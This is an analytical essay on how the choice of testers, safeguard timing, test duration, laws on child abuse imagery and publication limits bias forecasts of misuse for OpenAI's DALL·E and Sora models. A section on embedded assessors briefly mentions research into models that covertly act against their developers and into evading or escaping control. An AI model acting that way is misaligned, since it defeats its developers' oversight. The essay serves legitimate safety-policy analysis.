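Before release, the developer decides who tests a model, what they may do with it and what they may publish. Each decision can bias the forecast, and adding more testers of the same kind does not correct the bias. If one in 1,000 members of the public would deliberately abuse the model, but the developer invites none of them, a preview with 10,000 users will reveal no more deliberate abuse than one with 400.

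### Who gets to test

In February 2022 OpenAI invited 23 outside researchers to red-team DALL·E 2, according to Vox. One of their main suggestions was to give the model only to trusted users at first, and OpenAI agreed. The roughly 400 people in the early preview were OpenAI employees and board members, and academics and artists the company had picked. They could use the model only for non-commercial purposes.

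A preview with testers like these will understate abuse because they have a lot to lose. An employee who makes a sexual fake of a colleague risks dismissal, and an artist who does so risks losing access that others are waiting for. The red team's advice probably prevented some harm in those weeks, but it also made the preview a worse guide to what the public would do.

OpenAI also asked the early users not to share photorealistic images with faces while it worked on the model's biases, and believed that this had limited harm. Khari Johnson of Wired spoke to about half of the red teamers for *DALL-E 2 Creates Incredible Images* (2022) and found that a number had recommended going further and releasing the model without any ability to generate faces, but OpenAI kept that ability. The recommendation shows that these testers took the danger seriously, but red teaming could show them only which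 abusive pictures were possible, not how many people would make them.

For Sora, OpenAI recruited early users mainly from the creative professions, working with artists, designers and film-makers from more than 60 countries. The outside red teamers who looked for abuse came from only nine countries, which OpenAI did not name. A tester may not recognise a politician, an ethnic insult or an election rumour from another country, so the red team probably missed abuse that would be obvious to people in the countries it left out.

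The artists also influenced the safeguards. OpenAI concluded from their feedback that Sora would have to be more flexible than ChatGPT about some sensitive subjects, and they persuaded it to let paying users avoid the visible watermark. These requests are reasonable for film-makers, but OpenAI described no similar programme for people likely to appear in fakes against their will, who might have asked for the opposite.

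The choice of testers affected the filter scores as well. OpenAI took the prompts for its Sora evaluations from early users, red teamers and GPT-4. The evaluations would therefore miss any kind of abuse that neither the users nor the red teamers thought of, unless GPT-4 happened to suggest it.

Invited users can still reveal a lot about accidents. OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card* describes an early trial with more than 100,000 requests, in which about 3,500 images contained public figures. The model sometimes drew them when nobody had asked for them by name. OpenAI responded by blocking more names and filtering out such images after generation. A preview with trusted users was a good way to find this problem because a well-behaved user can run into it as easily as a malicious one, but it would have been a poor way to estimate how many people wanted to use the model to humiliate a classmate.

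### What testers do not see

Testers usually work with a different version of the product from the one the public will get. OpenAI explains in *Reducing bias and improving safety in DALL·E 2* that during the preview it began rejecting uploads with realistic faces and attempts to depict public figures. The red team had started work two months before that preview. A tester's accurate warning about the earlier version could therefore look like a false alarm later.

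Unfinished safeguards bias a forecast upwards, while the absence of an audience biases it downwards. Sora 2 came with a social feed, comments and messaging, and the outside testers, from OpenAI's Red Team Network, examined some of the product's safeguards as well as the model. OpenAI published scores for how often its filters blocked unsafe videos, but nothing comparable on how far the videos that got through would spread. Testers can check whether a filter keeps a violent clip out of the feed, but they cannot discover that a fake of police pepper-spraying protesters will get millions of views on other networks, because that depends on people outside the test.

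Previews also tend to exclude buying and selling. In the press reports that Marchal and colleagues studied, intimate imagery was linked to profit slightly more often than to harassment. The DALL·E 2 preview prohibited commercial use, so it would not have revealed this kind of abuse for profit even if OpenAI had admitted someone inclined to commit it.

A developer that ignores competitors may overestimate abuse of its own service, because a rival with weaker safeguards draws abusers away. It will also underestimate the abuse the public faces overall, because it counts only what people will do with its own model. Both errors were possible with DALL·E 2 once Stable Diffusion was available.

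### How long testing lasts

OpenAI has published the following information about outside red teaming of its media models:

| Model | Outside red teamers | Dates |
|---|---|---|
| DALL·E 2 | 23 | From February 2022, before the April preview |
| GPT-4o (voice) | More than 100 | March to June 2024 |
| Sora | Number not given, in nine countries | Early 2024, then September to December 2024 |
| Sora 2 | Number not given | Not given |

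These dates do not show that testing of media models has become shorter. Sora's main test period was longer than the gap between the start of red teaming and the preview for DALL·E 2. For Sora 2, OpenAI gave neither the dates nor the number of testers, so outsiders cannot tell whether its testing was longer or shorter. Start and end dates are also a poor measure of effort. Sora's testers examined about 15,000 generations in at most 100 days, or at least 150 a day on average, but a few people could have done most of that work, or many could have each spent an afternoon on it.

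The evidence that testing is rushed is better for text models. TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test* reports that METR, an organisation that measures how well AI systems carry out long tasks on their own, complained of having less time to test OpenAI's o3 than the earlier o1. OpenAI denied that it was compromising on safety. One organisation's complaint about a text model is weak evidence about image or video testing, though developers of both face the same competitive pressure.

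Giving testers too little time makes a forecast too optimistic, because some ways round a filter take many attempts to find. If they start earlier, however, they spend their time on a less finished product. The British safety organisation Apollo Research notes in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that outsiders often tested only the final version, shortly before release, and argues for letting them in much earlier. Apollo is mainly concerned with models that act against their developers, which can happen inside the company before any release. The public cannot misuse a video generator until it comes out, so late tests of the finished app matter more for media misuse than for Apollo's concern. Ideally, testers would start early and then repeat their most successful attacks on the version that the company releases.

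### When a test may be a crime

Developers have the least direct evidence about one of the gravest harms, sexual images of children. In Britain it is illegal to make or possess such images, including those generated by AI, so anyone who tests whether a model can produce them may commit an offence if it does. The Internet Watch Foundation's *AI imagery getting more ‘extreme’ as IWF welcomes new rules* (2025) explains that testers faced this risk even if they created the material inadvertently. The *Frontier AI Trends Report* from the AI Security Institute, the British government's AI testing body, describes the material as illegal "in all contexts", with no exception for developers or child-protection organisations.

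Developers use indirect measures instead. For Sora, OpenAI wrote that it had followed the recommendations of Thorn, a child-protection charity, "in compliance with legal restrictions". It also published results for a filter that recognises children in pictures, which missed 34 of 1,589 realistic pictures of children, or about 2 percent. That figure measures how well the filter recognises children, not how often the whole system would let abuse material through. In the Sora 2 system card, OpenAI gave filter scores for six categories, including sexual content involving adults, but none for sexual content involving children.

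The size of this error is hard to measure because there is no direct result to compare with the estimate, but it probably makes the forecast too optimistic. A company that could not lawfully look for failures learns very little from finding none, but readers may be reassured when it reports none.

#### Britain's authorised testers

In November 2025, the British government proposed in *New law to tackle AI child abuse images at source* that ministers be able to designate AI developers and charities, such as the Internet Watch Foundation, as authorised testers. Hanson (2025) wrote in *Letter from Lord Hanson to Lord Davies detailing government amendments* that the new legal defence would also cover tests for extreme pornography and non-consensual intimate images.

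The UK's Crime and Policing Act became law on 29 April 2026, according to *Deepfakes to Deletion Orders* (Tang, 2026). The Act makes it a crime to adapt, possess or supply a model designed to make sexual images of children, with a maximum sentence of five years. A minister may permit relevant organisations to possess such models for an appropriate purpose, such as finding out what the models can do to help prevent crime (UK government factsheet, *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, 2026).

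The Act did not authorise any testers by itself. Papers published by the UK Parliament show that the defence depends on regulations that Parliament must approve. The related offence has also been slow to take effect. Tang expected the Act to be in force on 29 June, but in August the official text of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026) still marked the sections on image generators as not in force. Authorised testing is also voluntary, so a company that would rather not know the results can choose not to seek permission.

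#### The position in the United States

Most of the large developers are American, and federal law gives their testers little protection. It bans computer-generated images that are indistinguishable from images of a real child being abused, and pictures altered to show an identifiable child. A person who possessed fewer than three such images has a defence if they promptly destroyed them or reported them to the police. This protects somebody who comes across a picture by accident, but a testing programme could not rely on it, because testers would aim to find as many failures as possible and keep a record of them.

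The courts have treated some purely synthetic material more leniently. In 2025 a federal judge in Wisconsin dismissed a charge against a man for possessing obscene AI-generated images of children at home, but let the charges of producing and distributing them go ahead. The decision hardly helps testers, who have to produce an image to show that a model can make it. *Why A US Ruling On AI Child Abuse Images Would Not Survive* (Gullon-Scott, 2026) contrasts the American approach with Britain's stricter law. A company with staff in both countries must follow both countries' laws, and British permission would not protect its employees in California.

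### Who controls what testers publish

On 26 November 2024, two weeks before Sora came out, a group of its volunteer testers gave the public access to it in protest. They posted an open letter to "corporate AI overlords" on Hugging Face, according to Goldman (2024) in *OpenAI’s Sora video tool was leaked by a group of artists*. Anyone could use their page to make ten-second clips. OpenAI ended this access after about three hours, according to TheWrap's *OpenAI’s Sora Video Tool Leaked by Artists Recruited as Beta Testers*.

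The artists objected to unpaid work, but some of their complaints are relevant to forecasting. Silicon Republic's *OpenAI’s Sora reportedly leaked by protesting artists* reports that OpenAI had told them they would be "early testers, red teamers and creative partners". They thought its real aim was publicity. According to Data Phoenix's *OpenAI's Sora may have been leaked by a group of early testers*, they wrote that OpenAI had to approve any Sora video before anyone could share it widely.

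OpenAI rejected the accusations, according to The Decoder's *Artists leak OpenAI's Sora video model to protest unpaid work* (2024). The company said that participation was voluntary and feedback was optional, and that artists only had to use the tool responsibly and keep certain details confidential. It also said that hundreds of artists had helped it decide which features and safeguards to work on first.

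These accounts are less contradictory than they sound, because a company can control what testers show without requiring them to say anything. More than 600 artists signed the letter, about twice the number of early users that OpenAI reported, so many signatories had never used the programme. The number of signatures therefore reflects sympathy with the letter rather than how many testers were unhappy.

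If the artists described the approval rule correctly, it distorted outsiders' forecasts more than OpenAI's own. The company could see all 500,000 requests, including the failures, while the public saw the videos OpenAI had approved, which were presumably among the best and least troubling. In the autumn of 2024, an academic who wanted to forecast Sora's misuse had to rely on that selection.

Confidentiality also makes it harder to learn from a bad forecast. Nobody outside OpenAI can tell whether Sora 2's red teamers warned about degrading videos of dead celebrities. If they gave no warning, OpenAI needed testers with more imagination or different experience. But if OpenAI released the app despite a warning, the forecast was good and the decision was at fault.

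A company's terms of service may forbid the tests that researchers it has not invited need to run. Reid Southen, a film artist, found that Midjourney would reproduce copyrighted film characters. Marcus and Southen wrote in IEEE Spectrum in January 2024 that the company banned him after he published his first results, then banned the new accounts he opened. Researchers who expect to be banned may choose another subject or withhold a finding, and the published evidence would then make a model look safer than it is.

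### What OpenAI's embedded assessors will examine

In September 2026 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised independent evaluators "employee-like access" to the company's systems. On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with the research organisations Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Their staff will work with internal material that earlier outside testers rarely saw, including training data and unreleased versions of models.

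None of the four assessments covers the misuse of images, voices or video. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* describes independent checks of the models' alignment, safeguards and monitoring systems. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes the company's explanation that the first phase concerns models "during training and internal use", a period in which the public has no access to them. The organisations will work on the following subjects:

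- Apollo will investigate whether models covertly act against their developers' intentions. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) gives the size of the team as six people, who will stay for four months.
- METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns from rewards for its actions. It also intends to test the company's monitoring again.
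- Goodfire will study the internal workings of models during training.
- Transluce will spend six weeks reviewing OpenAI's own alignment tests, according to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. These cover "manipulation", but by a model, not by a person who uses a model to deceive somebody.

The pattern is older than this programme. For GPT-5, OpenAI arranged outside assessments of autonomy, deception, laboratory planning and cyberattacks (*Strengthening safety with external testing*). In September 2026, its priority for outside assessors was to test whether safeguards prevented help with cyberattacks and biological weapons (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). OpenAI is giving its best outside access to researchers who study severe risks, for much the same reason that its Preparedness Framework tracks those risks and no longer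 tracks persuasion. It can defend that choice, since a model that escapes control could do far more damage than a fake video, but the choice will not improve forecasts of media misuse.

The terms are still relevant because they could be applied to media models. Apollo will publish two reports. OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information, including evidence behind its conclusions, but it cannot ask for a removal just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses, Apollo can say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions.

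Critics think the access is too narrow. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, points out in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the organisations seem to be allowed to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal messages. She values interviews because employees "help you find your blind spots". OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for such assessments and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the organisations over time.

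OpenAI's staff knew before the launch of Sora 2 that users could make videos of copyrighted characters, but the model's system card did not mention it. An assessor who had talked to the product team could have reported the omission.

### Why developers restrict access

Developers have good reasons to limit testing. The protest over Sora showed that a few testers can open an unreleased model to everybody. OpenAI could switch Sora off after three hours because the model ran on OpenAI's computers, but Stability AI could not do the same after Stable Diffusion's weights leaked. A developer that hands over a model's weights for testing therefore has to trust every recipient.

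Wider access also helps competitors, as OpenAI warned when it announced DALL·E 2. A larger preview gives them more examples to study. This argument is weaker once comparable models are on the market, as they were for voice cloning by the time OpenAI announced Voice Engine.

The most serious objection to making previews more representative is that testing can harm people. If a preview includes enough ordinary people to measure how often they abuse a model, some of them will do so, and their victims will not have agreed to take part. This is why the DALL·E 2 red team, which had no commercial interest in secrecy, recommended a restricted release.

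But none of these reasons justifies withholding basic facts about the tests. OpenAI could have published the number of Sora 2 red teamers, their countries and the dates of their work without helping a competitor or an abuser.

### Which remedies would correct which bias

A developer could reduce selection bias by choosing some of its preview testers at random from the waiting list. People on the list are keener on the technology than the average person, but the company has not chosen them for their good behaviour. A random sample could still miss rare abusers. To protect the public, the developer could block sharing outside the preview and look only at what testers try to make, although this would discourage anyone who wanted to embarrass a victim in front of others.

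Developers could also hire people who deal with abuse, such as hotline analysts and fraud investigators. These specialists can't say how many people will misuse a new model either, but they know which schemes make money and which victims rarely complain. They could therefore help rank the harms, which OpenAI's early lists did not do.

Mistakes about the setting are harder to correct, because no private test includes a real audience. A limited launch in one country would come closest, if the developer stopped videos from leaving the app. To account for competitors' tools, the developer could ask its testers to attempt the same abuse with those already on sale and report the difference in cost and quality, which would give at least a rough idea of how much risk the new tool adds.

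When testers have little time, a useful first step would be to publish the dates of the test, the hours worked and the version tested. Readers could then give a rushed test less weight, although the test itself would be no better. Repeating the successful attacks on the finished product would help more, but it would delay release by a few days if the safeguards failed.

Only legislators can remove the legal obstacle. Britain's legal defence for testers should help once ministers have designated who qualifies, particularly if those testers may publish how often a model failed without publishing the requests they used. An American equivalent would help more because more of the developers are there. Congress would have to write it narrowly, since offenders could otherwise claim that their collections were research.

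To support independent testing, Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues asked companies in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024) to promise not to sue researchers who test models in good faith and follow disclosure rules. They also asked for protection against losing an account, for example through an independent body that vets researchers or hears their appeals. They considered companies' own access programmes a poor substitute because the company chooses who takes part. Such protections would have covered Southen's accounts. They could not prevent prosecution, so they would not help with tests involving images of child abuse.

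*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre et al., 2025) proposed a standard form for reporting flaws, disclosure programmes open to outsiders, and a central body to pass each report to every company it might affect. This body would be especially useful for media models, because people reuse the same tricks across them. For example, a formal report on the fake news clips that Time's journalists made with Veo 3 could have given OpenAI the exact prompts they used.

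Uninvited researchers, however, can usually test a model only after its release. Legal protection for them would therefore improve the forecast for the next version, but not the first forecast for a new modality. For the first release, the public depends on the testers whom the company invites, so their right to publish matters more. Terms like Apollo's would let a media red team state what it had warned about, what it could not examine and whether the company had removed anything from its report. The company could also ask each red teamer, before launch, to estimate the probability and likely scale of the main harms, and publish the answers a year later. The answers would still come from a selected group, but the public could check them against what happened.
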